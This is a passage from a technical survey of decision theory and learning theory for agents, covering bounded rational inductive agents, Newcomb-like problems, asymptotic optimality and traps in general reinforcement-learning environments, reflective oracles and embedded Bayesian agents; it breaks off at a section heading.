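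Boaster loses most of its money in the first round and then has to save its allowance until it can outbid Steady. It wins at round 629 and next at about round 34,300, and each later gap is about 55 times as long as the one before. Its record falls by 0.7 at every test and so tends to −∞, as coverage requires. The agent loses 0.4 at each test, so it loses only 1.2 in total over the three tests before round 34,000.

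The same reasoning works in general. The hypotheses never have negative wealth, so together they cannot lose more than the money handed out. The agent's total overestimation therefore has the same bound, and its average overestimation tends to 0. A rejected hypothesis had too little money to bid its full promise, so its wealth was below 1. If the agent rejects a hypothesis infinitely often despite an unlimited total allowance, that hypothesis must have won infinitely often and lost an unlimited amount.

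The auction takes little computation. Only finitely many hypotheses need to have received money by any given round, so the agent needs time of order g(t) · q(t), where q can grow as slowly as one likes. The agent does need more time than the hypotheses are allowed, at least if it keeps facing real choices with an estimate below 1. Otherwise, some hypothesis could simulate the agent, promise 1 in those rounds and always recommend an option the agent doesn't take, so the agent would never test it. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Oesterheld contrasts the auction, which only has to find the highest bid, with the algorithm for Garrabrant inductors, which has to search for prices at which the market balances.

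The auction may still learn very slowly. Under the rule 1/(n · i²), the tenth hypothesis on the list needs about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to save 0.5. The rule 1/(√n · i²) meets the same conditions and cuts this to about 660 rounds, but it also gives hypotheses like Boaster more money to waste. Oesterheld describes this as a balance between finding good hypotheses early and spending little time on bad ones.

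### What the agent learns to get

The argument for the five-and-ten problem generalises. Suppose that in every round some option gives a reward of at least Lₜ if the agent takes it, and that an efficient program can identify the option and compute Lₜ. In the long run, a BRIA's average reward is then at least the average of Lₜ. Unlike modal UDT, a BRIA doesn't need to prove that the option gives this reward. The guarantee only has to be true, because then the hypothesis that promises Lₜ never fails a test.

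Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for lotteries. If an option's payoffs are independent random draws with efficiently computable means μₜ, a BRIA's long-run average reward is almost surely at least the average of μₜ. The proof uses hypotheses that promise slightly less than μₜ. By the law of large numbers, such a hypothesis builds up a positive record over many tests, so the agent cannot keep rejecting it.

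The result also covers payoffs that are fully determined but too hard to predict. The payoffs must count as random for any program with the agent's computing time. This means that if such a program selects infinitely many rounds in advance, the average difference between payoff and μₜ in those rounds must tend to 0. The condition has to hold for selected rounds because the agent itself selects the test rounds. The printed definition requires the sum of the differences to tend to 0, but even fair coin flips fail that condition, and the proof uses the average.

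For example, suppose the agent chooses in round t between the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π, which pays 0 or 1, and a fixed payment xₜ. If it cannot predict these digits, it learns to take the digit when xₜ is below 0.5 and the fixed payment when xₜ is above 0.5. With fixed payments spread evenly between 0 and 1, it earns 0.625 on average, while always taking the digit or always taking the fixed payment earns 0.5.

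Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent can go wrong if it ignores promises and follows whichever hypothesis has the highest average reward per test. Suppose the options are numbers, and the agent's reward is the number it chooses. The options are 0.6 and 0.9 in rich rounds, and 0.1 and 0.3 in poor rounds. If the agent tests "take the largest" only in poor rounds, this rule averages 0.3. A worse rule that takes the 0.6, tested only in rich rounds, averages 0.6 and looks twice as good. With promises, "take the largest" can promise 0.9 in rich rounds and 0.3 in poor ones, and it keeps its promise whenever the agent tests it.

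### Newcomb's problem and a weaker predictor

With a perfect predictor, an agent that one-boxes always gets $1,000,000. The theorem on guaranteed rewards therefore implies that a BRIA learns to one-box. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that BRIAs generally make the same choices as evidential decision theory on such problems.

They contrast this with minimising regret, a common goal in research on learning from rewards. Regret is the difference between what the agent earned and what the best fixed option, or the best of a set of advisers, would have earned in the same rounds. Consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent takes the first option with probability p. The first option pays 0.25 + 0.5p and the second pays 0.25 + 0.75p. An agent that always takes the first option gets 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because the second would have paid 1. An agent that always takes the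 second gets 0.25 and has no regret. Minimising regret therefore leads to the lowest possible reward, because regret is calculated as if the payoffs would stay the same when the agent's action changes.

The theorem on guaranteed rewards implies that a BRIA two-boxes in ASP, where the predictor is weaker than the agent, though the paper does not discuss this problem. Let Pₜ be the predictor's probability for one-boxing, and suppose an efficient hypothesis can compute it. Two-boxing then pays 1,000,000 · Pₜ + 1,000. A hypothesis that recommends two-boxing and promises this amount always keeps its promise, so the agent's average reward must be at least the average of this amount in the long run. One-boxing pays 1,000 less, so the agent can reach that average only by two-boxing on all but a vanishing share of rounds. The predictor learns to expect this, so the agent ends up with about a thousand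 dollars per round, like LIDT.

This follows from the criterion itself, so no BRIA can avoid it. With a perfect predictor, the same strategy fails because a hypothesis that promises $1,001,000 for two-boxing gets $1,000 at every test. Whether a BRIA one-boxes therefore depends on whether its hypotheses can compute the prediction before it chooses.

### Agents that play each other

Suppose two BRIAs repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, if only one defects, 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. (Dividing by 3 brings them between 0 and 1.) The most a player can guarantee with a fixed action, its *maximin* payoff, is 1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a *folk theorem*, which says that for any mix of outcomes that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, some pair of BRIAs comes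 arbitrarily close to that mix in the long run. Conversely, every BRIA gets at least its maximin payoff in the long run, as long as its class includes, for each action, a hypothesis that always recommends it.

Mutual cooperation is therefore possible. The players can also reach a result where one always cooperates, for an average payoff of 1.2, and the other defects 40% of the time, for an average of 2.4.

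The proof constructs the two agents as a pair. To get close to mutual cooperation, both agents always estimate a reward of 1.5, and they cooperate in 96% of rounds without testing any hypotheses. In the other 4%, one agent tries an action while the other defects, which is the worst response to either action. Each agent tests hypotheses only when it is the one trying an action, so every hypothesis it tests earns at most 1. Hypotheses that promise more than 1.5 fall short by at least 0.5 per test, and the agents may reject them forever.

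The hypothesis "defect, promise 3" is rejected in this way, which seems reasonable. But so is "cooperate, promise 1.9", although cooperating yields a reward of 2 on 96% of rounds. The criterion allows this because the agent can choose which rounds count as tests. In the folk theorem for repeated games, punishment deters players who care about later rounds. BRIAs aim only at the current reward, so here punishment works by making rival hypotheses fail their tests.

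This makes the theorem much weaker than a recommendation. It shows that, for each of many outcomes, some pair of BRIAs reaches it, but not which outcome two separately designed BRIAs will reach. The lower bound can also be very low. In matching pennies, one player wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. No fixed action guarantees either player a win, so the theorem allows a BRIA that wins only 1% of rounds, although choosing at random would win half.

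Oesterheld said on AXRP that without such coordinated tests, two exact copies learn to cooperate because they always make the same move, so cooperating always yields a reward of 2. If the agents differ, a hypothesis in one may find a way to defect that is uncorrelated with the other's move, for example by using a pixel in its camera image. In his experiments, the agents generally learned to defect, although their hypotheses were fairly simple. He was unsure whether cooperation would arise without fine-tuning.

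He also says that different versions of the paper contain different results, including one that play converges to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. The 2023 paper claims in its conclusion to justify Nash equilibrium play, but it contains no theorem that does so and lists convergence to mixed Nash equilibria as an open question.

### What testing costs

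A Garrabrant inductor can try out a new trader with so little money that the trader hardly affects the prices, but an agent can test advice about actions only by following it. On AXRP, Oesterheld accepts that a BRIA will therefore occasionally make a disastrous decision if some hypothesis recommends it. The average loss per decision still tends to 0, because each reward lies between 0 and 1 and bad tests become rare.

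This accounting leaves out effects on later rounds. Suppose waiting gives a reward of 0.5 in every round, while pressing a button gives 0.9 once and reduces the reward of every option to 0 from then on. An agent that always waits is not a BRIA. If its estimates are accurate, it rejects "press, promise 0.9" in every round without ever testing it, and if it always expects at least 0.9, it overestimates. An agent that presses the button and then learns to expect 0 can meet the criterion. The criterion therefore rules out the agent that does better in a *trap*, where no later action can repair the damage. The agent would have to test a hypothesis that promised 0.9 for pressing even if pressing gave no reward at first.

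The theorems still hold here because they compare the agent's reward with what the options yield in the rounds it actually reaches. After the button is pressed, those options yield nothing. The criterion is reasonable when each round is a fresh problem, or when a whole episode of fixed length counts as one round and the hypotheses recommend complete plans for it.

For decisions with lasting effects, Oesterheld suggested that hypotheses could promise the discounted sum of future rewards and receive it gradually. He thought this would probably work but had not analysed it in detail. A hypothesis with a good 100-step plan would have to bid less, because another might outbid it halfway through and ruin the plan.

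Nobody seems to have published an extension of the criterion since 2023. Oesterheld's later work, the subject of AXRP's *49* (2026), concerns games between programs that can read each other's code. *Economy of Minds* (2026) uses a related auction that does handle sequences of actions. The highest bidder acts, collects any reward, and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. An agent can thus profit from an unrewarded step if that step leads to a state where others will bid highly for control. The BRIA proofs do not directly apply to this auction, since they rely on each winner receiving the full reward for its recommendation before the next auction.

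## What general reinforcement-learning environments demand

LIDT, ADT and BRIAs all treat each step as a separate problem. In most worlds, though, an action changes what the agent can do later. In a *general reinforcement-learning environment*, the next observation and reward may depend in any way on the whole history of actions, observations and rewards. The environment never resets, and the agent may never face the same situation twice.

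Most research on reinforcement learning makes much stronger assumptions about the environment. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the latest observation and action, and many theorems also require that the agent can get from any state to any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, point out that these assumptions do not fit a chatbot, because a conversation never returns to an earlier state.

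General environments are still Cartesian, so they leave out copies of the agent and predictors that read its code. But their theory covers long plans, unlimited hypotheses and irreparable mistakes much more fully than the theories in the previous sections do.

### Optimal in the long run

Let the value V(π, h) be the expected discounted sum of rewards after history h if the agent follows policy π, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let V\*(h) be the highest value that any policy could get from the same point. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two standards, which a policy must meet in every environment of a given class. With hₜ for the history before step t, they are:

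- *strong asymptotic optimality*: V\*(hₜ) − V(π, hₜ) → 0
- *weak asymptotic optimality*: the average of this difference over the first t steps → 0

The weak form permits infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as they take up a vanishing share of the time.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy meets the strong standard in all deterministic computable environments, at least if the discount function is computable. Their argument is easy to follow with a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward k steps away counts 0.9ᵏ as much as an immediate one. In environment μ, "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0.

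1. The value of a strongly optimal policy in μ must approach 0.5. Three downs in a row would cut it to at most 0.9³ · 0.5 ≈ 0.36, so after some step T the policy never takes three downs in a row.
2. Let ν be the same as μ, except that three downs in a row after step T unlock a reward of 1 for every later down.
3. The policy never unlocks this reward. It therefore has the same history in ν as in μ, and its value is at most 0.5.
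4. Taking down at every step from then on is worth at least 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. The policy stays more than 0.2 below the optimum forever.

This argument can fail for an agent that chooses at random. Suppose the agent chooses down at step t with probability t^(−1/3), independently at each step. This probability tends to 0, so the agent's value in μ approaches 0.5. But the probability of three downs in a row starting at step t is about 1/t, and these probabilities sum to infinity, so the agent makes infinitely many such runs and would find the reward in ν.

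Cohen and colleagues use random exploration to achieve strong optimality in all computable environments, including random ones. Their agent, Inq, considers exploratory plans of every length and is more likely to follow a plan the more it expects to learn from it. It decides at each step whether to continue a plan, because committing to long plans would make its value collapse repeatedly. Since Inq has only a finite amount of information to gain, its probability of exploring tends to 0. The proof requires a bounded horizon, meaning that the agent does not become ever more far-sighted as it ages.

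Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that meets the weak standard under geometric discounting, the kind used above. The agent goes through a list of environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At each step k, it also has probability 1/k of starting a burst of about log k random actions. If its current model omits something valuable, the agent will eventually take the right actions by chance during a burst, and what it observes will refute the model. With natural logarithms, these bursts take up only about 100 of the first million steps. The agent is not computable, because no program can list all the computable environments and nothing else.

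Under other kinds of discounting, even weak optimality can be impossible. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), then at any step t, half of the remaining weight lies beyond step 2t. To rule out a hidden reward, the agent would repeatedly have to explore for about as long as it has already run, which would take up a fixed share of its time. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy can be weakly optimal under this discounting.

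### Why optimal agents walk into traps

Neither standard penalises an agent for entering a trap, because V\* is the best value achievable from the agent's current history. Suppose the first action opens one of two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, whatever the agent does later. Every agent is optimal from the second step on, whichever door it chose. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent which deliberately entered an inescapable "hell" would count as optimal.

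Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) argue in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that the standards can even require such behaviour. They assume that the true environment never offers near-maximal rewards forever. A strongly optimal agent must then try every computable plan infinitely often in every recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring. To see why, suppose it tries some plan only n times. Another computable environment behaves identically up to that point, but gives maximal rewards forever after one more attempt. The agent's history fits both environments, so it can't be optimal in the second without trying the plan again.

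If each attempt at some plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has less than a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 attempts. So with probability 1, the agent either destroys itself or eventually runs out of opportunities to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents, but only for opportunities that arise on a positive share of steps.

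### Regret

*Regret* compares the agent with the policy that would have been best from the beginning. After m steps it is

R(m) = the highest expected total reward of any policy − the agent's expected total reward

Here the rival policy is evaluated on its own history, including the consequences of its own actions, whereas the regret discussed in connection with BRIAs held the payoffs fixed while changing the agent's choice. Regret is *sublinear* if R(m)/m tends to 0. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) calls a class of environments learnable if some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret on it.

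Regret counts the reward an agent loses to traps, but no agent can keep it sublinear in general environments. In the example with two doors, every agent chooses one of them with probability at least ½, so the agent's regret is at least m/2 in the environment where that door is the bad one.

Leike and colleagues therefore require *recoverability*. An agent that follows the worst policy for t − 1 steps and then switches to the optimal one must have nearly the same expected value at step t as an agent that followed the optimal policy throughout, with the difference tending to 0 as t grows. Under this assumption and some conditions on discounting, they prove sublinear regret for Thompson sampling, which repeatedly draws an environment from the agent's current beliefs and follows the best policy for it for a while. In earlier work, *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary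 Dependence* similarly identifies traps as the main difficulty for countable classes of environments, and *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) gives sufficient conditions for learning that limit how much harm a mistake can do later.

Leike notes that without recoverability, even the optimal policy can have linear regret because it discounts the future. In the button example from the last section, waiting gives a reward of 0.5 per step, while pressing gives 0.9 once and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.4, pressing has a value of 0.54 and waiting 0.5. The optimal policy therefore presses the button and forgoes 0.5 on every later step.

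### Sequences of actions

The table compares the theories from the previous sections with Inq, which was built for general environments:

| Theory | Sequences of actions | Hypotheses | Dangerous actions | Speed | Where its guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal UDT | one choice or one finite plan | none; it has the world's source code | does not experiment | needs a halting oracle | provably extensional problems, with the right axiom |
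| LIDT | one step | unlimited | explores them | limit only | no general optimality theorem |
| Repaired ADT | one step | finite list | tries them if they look best | limit only | a true embedder that passes both filters |
| BRIA | one step or one fixed episode | all efficiently computable ones | tests them if they promise enough | bound on overestimation, otherwise limit only | rewards of options in the rounds it reaches |
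| Inq | unlimited | all computable environments | tries everything | limit only, and uncomputable | all computable Cartesian environments |

An agent that compares single steps never finds the reward in environment ν, because the first "down" action pays less than "up". The same short-sightedness contributes to the failures on ASP. Suppose the predictor's probability for one-boxing is the share of one-boxing among the agent's last 100 choices. Compared with two-boxing, one-boxing costs $1,000 now but adds $10,000 to each of the next 100 payoffs. Even with a discount factor of 0.9, these gains are worth about $90,000. LIDT and BRIAs ignore the later payoffs and two-box. A patient agent would one-box to improve its record, but patience doesn't help if the predictor reads the agent's code instead of its record.

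Modal UDT can treat a whole plan as a single action. With two actions and two possible observations per step, a ten-step plan has to specify an action for 1,023 situations, so there are about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ plans. A halting oracle can handle this many, but a general environment has no last step, so there would be infinitely many plans, and modal UDT needs a finite list of actions.

Inserting whole policies into ADT's embedders works if the problem consists of short episodes that each start afresh. In an open-ended environment, the agent learns how good a policy is only after following it for a long time, but ADT's theorem about the true embedder requires feedback by the next step. ADT also chooses an embedder again at every step, so it may abandon a plan halfway through.

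Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, avoid this problem for an agent much like ADT in Cartesian environments. Their agent has a finite list of environments, follows the best policy for the one where it can achieve the highest value, and deletes an environment when an observation contradicts it. With geometric discounting and deterministic environments, the agent's plan remains the most optimistic one until an observation contradicts it, so the agent keeps following it until then. This proof does not carry over to ADT because ADT's scores depend on the inductor's predictions of ADT's own actions. In the game of chicken, ADT switches between embedders even though it learns nothing new about the game.

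### An unlimited list of hypotheses

Sunehag and Hutter also bound the number of steps on which their agent does badly. An environment on the list can mislead the agent only until an observation contradicts that environment, so the number of bad steps is at most proportional to the length of the list. With ten deterministic environments and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent falls short of the optimum by more than 1% of the maximum value on at most 460 steps.

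This bound is useless for an infinite list, such as the earlier one for the button that always gives an electric shock. Embedder k on that list predicts k shocks and then a reward of 1 per press, so after any number of shocks, some embedder still predicts a reward of 1 for the next press. If a shock is worth 0 and leaving the button alone is worth 0.5, the optimistic agent keeps pressing and gets 0 forever instead of 0.5.

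ADT's reality filter should soften this result. Once the inductor has learned to predict another shock, embedder k's gap equals the probability p that ADT will press. Its score is then 1 − p/δₜ, which exceeds 0.5 only if p is below δₜ/2, so ADT would press less often as the tolerance δₜ shrinks. But this calculation covers only one example, and ADT's optimality theorem applies only to finite lists.

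The complexity penalty mentioned earlier stops the pressing, but it can do so too early. If an optimistic agent subtracts 0.1 · log₂(k + 1) from embedder k's prediction, it presses 31 times and stops for good. If the button would have started to give rewards after 40 shocks, the agent loses 0.5 per step forever.

The penalty could instead shrink over time. If it shrinks slowly enough that the agent presses only about log₂ t times in the first t steps, the average loss per step from shocks approaches zero, and the agent eventually discovers any reward. Finding a reward that comes after 40 shocks takes about two trillion steps. The allowances in the BRIA auction limit testing in a similar way.

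A Bayesian agent replaces the penalty with a probability for each hypothesis. In an example from Cohen and colleagues' paper on traps, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky one either gives 0 forever or switches from 0 to 1 permanently at some unknown step. The agent assigns a probability of ½ to the risky action giving 0 forever and divides the rest among the possible switching steps, with less for later ones. At the start, trying the risky action once has an expected value of 0.5875, so the agent should explore. After a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt has an expected value of at most 0.455, so the agent should stop. It will then miss the higher reward if the switch happens at step 1,000. AIXI can stop exploring for similar reasons, which is why it isn't asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given what happens to agents that never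 stop exploring.

### One chance instead of many

A shrinking penalty works only because the agent loses just one step to each shock. If the third press were fatal, the agent would never reach the fourth, however slowly it went.

An agent that explores at random will eventually take a fatal action that remains available if it decides independently at each step and its exploration probabilities add up to infinity. If the sum is finite, the agent may survive, but only because it almost surely stops exploring after finitely many attempts. LIDT explores at a constant rate, so its sum is infinite. With a 1% chance per step of trying a fatal action, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps.

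ADT's optimism and the BRIA criterion also lead agents to try untested actions. Bad trials are acceptable in these theories because each problem is new and the agent quickly learns the result. Modal UDT doesn't have to experiment, but only because it starts with a full description of its world.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more modest goal for dangerous environments, which is to do at least as well as a mentor in the long run. Their agent, Mentee, achieves this. It explores only by letting the mentor choose the action, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. The probability that it defers to the mentor tends to 0. The mentor need not be an expert but must avoid traps. Mentee can miss anything the mentor never tries, so its guarantee is much weaker than asymptotic optimality.

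### How long learning takes

For small classes of environments, researchers can calculate how fast regret must grow. With K options whose payoffs are independent random draws, the worst-case regret after T steps is at least of order √(K · T). For ten options and a million steps, this is about 3,000, ignoring a constant factor. Leike and colleagues think concrete rates are probably impossible for general environments because the class is too large. Their theorem shows that average regret tends to 0 but gives no rate.

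The non-Cartesian theories do no better overall. ADT's guarantees hold in the limit, and nobody has shown how quickly the true embedder's error shrinks. Modal UDT has no learning period, but it needs to know whether statements have proofs, however long those proofs are.

BRIAs have one useful finite bound. With the allowance of 1/(n · i²) from the last section, the agent overestimates its rewards by at most about 24 in total over the first million rounds. But this bound doesn't shorten the wait for a good hypothesis far down the list.

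### Which environments count as fair

A Cartesian environment responds only to actions, so two agents that take the same actions get the same rewards. Fairness conditions are still needed, because the evil problem also arises in Cartesian environments. For any computable deterministic policy π, Lattimore and Hutter construct a computable environment that runs π on the history so far and gives reward 0 for the action π would take and 1 for any other. π gets 0 at every step, while another policy could get 1, so π isn't even weakly optimal.

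Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a computable agent could avoid this result by choosing actions at random, though they thought it unlikely. A variant of their environment rules this out when there are two actions. The environment can calculate the agent's probabilities as precisely as it needs to and reward only the action the agent is less likely to take. The agent then gets at most slightly more than half of the available reward.

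Inq avoids this defeat only because it is uncomputable, so no environment in the class can run it. Lattimore and Hutter also doubt that an agent will usually face such an environment, since it has to be about as complex as the agent it defeats. They make an exception for environments that are themselves learning agents, where each side may need to keep becoming more complex than the other. An agent that faces predictors or copies of itself is in this position, so a theory of such agents has to restrict the environments or weaken the standard of optimality.

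Modal UDT is optimal on extensional problems only with an axiom chosen for each problem, and the first attempt to repair ADT excluded environments in which its argmax agent has regrets. The BRIA criterion instead weakens the standard of optimality. In Lattimore and Hutter's environment, a BRIA gets a reward of 0 whichever action it takes, so a hypothesis that predicts a reward of 1 for either action fails every test. The agent can therefore meet the criterion with an average reward of 0, even though another agent in its place could get 1 at every step.

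## Extending reinforcement-learning theory to agents that are predicted or copied

AIXI and Inq are uncomputable, so neither can include a copy of itself among the environments it considers. Enlarging the class of environments does not help by itself, because the optimal agent for the larger class is usually harder to compute than anything in it. Since 2015, several researchers have tried to solve this problem while keeping the long histories and learning guarantees of reinforcement learning.

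### An oracle that may answer at random

Suppose two deterministic programs play matching pennies, where the first wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ, and each can predict the other's move. Then no pair of moves is consistent, because the losing program would have switched. A halting oracle doesn't solve this, because it lets a machine predict ordinary programs but not other machines that use the oracle.

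Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, replace it with an oracle that answers questions about programs that call the same oracle. A question consists of a program M, which may toss coins, and a fraction p. Let P(M = 1) be the probability that M returns 1 when it runs with the oracle. The oracle is *reflective* if it follows these rules:

- If P(M = 1) > p, it answers 1.
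- If P(M = 1) < p, it answers 0.
- If P(M = 1) = p, it may answer at random, with any probability.

The last rule removes the liar paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself returns 1 with probability above ½, and returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, the program would always return 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering 0 would also be wrong, because the program would then always return 1. But if the oracle answers 1 with probability ½, the program returns 1 with probability exactly ½, so the rules permit the random answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle follows the rules for all programs that halt with probability 1.

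An agent with two actions, 0 and 1, needs to ask only one question. Let u(a) be its expected utility, between 0 and 1, if it takes action a in a world program that may call other agents. Let E be a program that returns 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

P(E = 1) is above ½ exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent asks the oracle whether it is above ½ and takes the answer as its action. The agent never runs E, so two agents whose world programs contain each other do not loop forever.

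In matching pennies, let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second players show heads. The formula gives q for the first player and 1 − p for the second. If q were above ½, the first player would always show heads, so p would be 1, the second player would always show tails, and q would be 0. A q below ½ leads to a similar contradiction. The only consistent values are p = q = ½, the game's Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every equilibrium of a game arises from some reflective oracle, so if a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the agents play.

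The other players are now ordinary parts of the world program, but the designer still supplies the action counterfactuals through u(a), which replaces the agent's output with a and leaves the rest of the world unchanged, as causal decision theory requires. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the earlier payoffs divided by 3, defecting adds ⅓ whatever the other player does. P(E = 1) is then ⅔, so the agent defects, even against an exact copy of itself. It two-boxes in Newcomb's problem for the same reason.

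### Agents in one another's hypotheses

These agents already know the world program, but a Bayesian agent that has to learn what the others will do starts with a prior over their strategies. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that play in an infinitely repeated game between such agents approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium if every player's prior contains a *grain of truth*, meaning it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. This condition is hard to meet because each player's best strategy depends on its own prior and must also appear in the priors of the others.

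*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the class contains the strategies "cooperate until step t or until the opponent defects, then defect forever" for every t, including one that never defects first. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is also in the class, so the condition holds. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside the class. Adding that response changes the priors again, and therefore the best responses.

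All the strategies that programs can carry out with access to a reflective oracle form a much larger class, which already contains the best responses to its own members.

1. Some programs never halt and so leave part of the probability unassigned. The oracle divides this missing probability among the actions, so every program gives a complete strategy and one can list them all.
2. A program with the oracle can also carry out a weighted mixture of all these strategies, which can serve as an agent's prior.
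3. The mixture and the rules of the game together form an environment in which the oracle lets the agent estimate the value of each action as precisely as it likes.
4. Estimates can't settle exact ties, but the agent can compare two actions with a single question to the oracle, as before. Its optimal strategy is therefore in the class.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The group, which includes Leike and Taylor from the 2016 paper, supplies the missing proof for computable repeated games in which each player knows its own payoffs and sees the others' actions. For every ε above zero, Bayesian players with priors of this kind eventually play almost as they would in an ε-Nash equilibrium,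 where no player can gain more than ε by switching strategy. The players do not need to know that the others are Bayesian.

The result is surprising for matching pennies, where a predictable player loses, because a Bayesian agent always has an optimal strategy that doesn't randomise. Dean Foster and Peyton Young had proved that convergence almost surely fails if small random real numbers are added to the payoffs. Rational players randomise only when two actions have exactly equal values, and the added numbers break every tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, which rules out arbitrary real perturbations, and that the oracle can divide the missing probability of non-halting programs so that the values are exactly equal. Reaching equilibrium therefore depends on an oracle that already makes the players' beliefs consistent with each other.

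If Bayesian agents do not know the game, they may, like AIXI, explore too little to learn to act optimally. Both papers therefore use Thompson sampling. With it, in any computable game, the probability that each agent's strategy is within ε of a best response tends to 1, even if the agents do not know at first that other agents exist. Like asymptotic optimality, this result compares strategies only from the history already reached, so it ignores damage from earlier traps. It also does not determine which equilibrium the agents approach. For example, patient players of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma could defect forever or cooperate under threat of punishment.

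Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is *limit-computable*. The closest the theory comes to an algorithm is therefore a program that produces better and better approximations to the oracle's answers, though nobody can tell how good the current approximation is. The proofs also require all players to use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for real agents. Without a shared oracle, players can fail to coordinate. Suppose two drivers must choose the same side of the road, and either side gives an equilibrium. If one driver's oracle selects the left and the other's selects the right, they crash even though each acts correctly by their own oracle.

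### Predicting one's own actions

An agent with a reflective oracle can consider hypotheses that contain copies of itself and still treat its own choice as an intervention from outside. Another approach uses hypotheses that jointly predict the agent's actions and percepts.

Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct version, *joint AIXI*. It uses Solomonoff's universal mixture, a weighted sum of all probability distributions over sequences that a program can approximate from below. Let ν(ha) be the probability that hypothesis ν gives to the history h followed by the action a. When the agent considers a, the weight of ν becomes

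w(ν | h, a) = w(ν) · ν(ha) / (the sum of w(ν′) · ν′(ha) over all hypotheses ν′)

Ordinary AIXI updates only on how well a hypothesis predicted the percepts. Joint AIXI also favours hypotheses that predicted its actions, so it treats an action as evidence about the world, as evidential decision theory does.

Joint AIXI may fail to learn its environment because its own actions may not follow any distribution in the mixture. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that returns each action as the next percept. They prove that for some sequence of actions, the mixture never fully learns this rule, because it infinitely often gives the correct percept a probability below some fixed number less than 1. The missing probability goes to the possibility that the sequence ends. Rescaling the predictions to exclude this possibility lets the mixture learn every deterministic environment in AIXI's class,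 whatever the actions are, but nobody knows whether this extends to random environments. The negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI may never choose such a sequence itself, so its failure remains unproven, although researchers had often taken it for granted.

*Self-AIXI*, proposed in 2023, uses separate mixtures to predict its environment and its own policy. It optimises only its next action and relies on its predictions of what it will do later. The original argument that it comes to act like AIXI assumed that its policy is in its own hypothesis class. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a class with this property. The argument also depends on a condition on how the agent acts after histories it would not produce, and nobody has shown that any class meets this condition.

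Self-AIXI's prior treats policy and environment as independent, so its actions are not evidence about other agents. Meulemans and colleagues drop this assumption. Their *embedded Bayesian agents* have beliefs about *universes*, each a joint distribution over the agent's actions and percepts. A universe includes the agent's own policy, the way it learns, and any other agents.

For example, suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives probability s to a universe where the other player always makes the same move as the agent, and 1 − s to one where the moves are independent. Suppose also that both universes give the agent's own move the same probability. The other player's probability of cooperating is then higher by s if the agent cooperates than if it defects. With the earlier payoffs, not divided by 3, that difference is worth 2s to the agent, while defecting adds 1 whatever the other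 player does. The agent therefore cooperates if s is above ½. An agent that treats its move as independent of the other player's defects for every s.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior produces such correlations. A program that describes a universe with two similar agents can use the same code for both, so it is shorter than one for two unrelated agents of the same complexity. They prove that under a Solomonoff prior, which favours short programs, the agent's policy and its environment always share some information. But the amount may be very small, and the example requires s to be above ½.

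They also define two new kinds of equilibrium. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each policy is a best response to the agent's own beliefs about the universe, including how its actions correlate with those of others. In an *embedded equilibrium*, each policy is a best response given the agents' true similarities. If each agent's prior gives positive weight to the true universe, the agents converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria. They reach embedded equilibria only under further conditions.

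The difference between the two matters because the convergence proof relies on a theorem about predictions of what actually happens. Suppose two copies always defect. In the true universe, the agent cooperates with probability zero, so by the formula above this universe loses all its weight when the agent considers cooperating. The agent must then evaluate cooperation using only universes other than the true one. If most of their weight lies on universes where the two moves are independent, both copies keep defecting, and nothing they observe will correct them. This is the five-and-ten problem, and it arises even though the agent predicts its own behaviour very well.

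To meet the condition on priors, Meulemans and colleagues construct a *Reflective Universal Inductor*, a predictor whose hypotheses include universes containing agents that use the same predictor. They prove that one exists for a class that includes all computable universes, and offer it as an alternative to reflective oracles. Agents that use it can predict one another consistently, but it is idealised, like the Solomonoff prior it extends.

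### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

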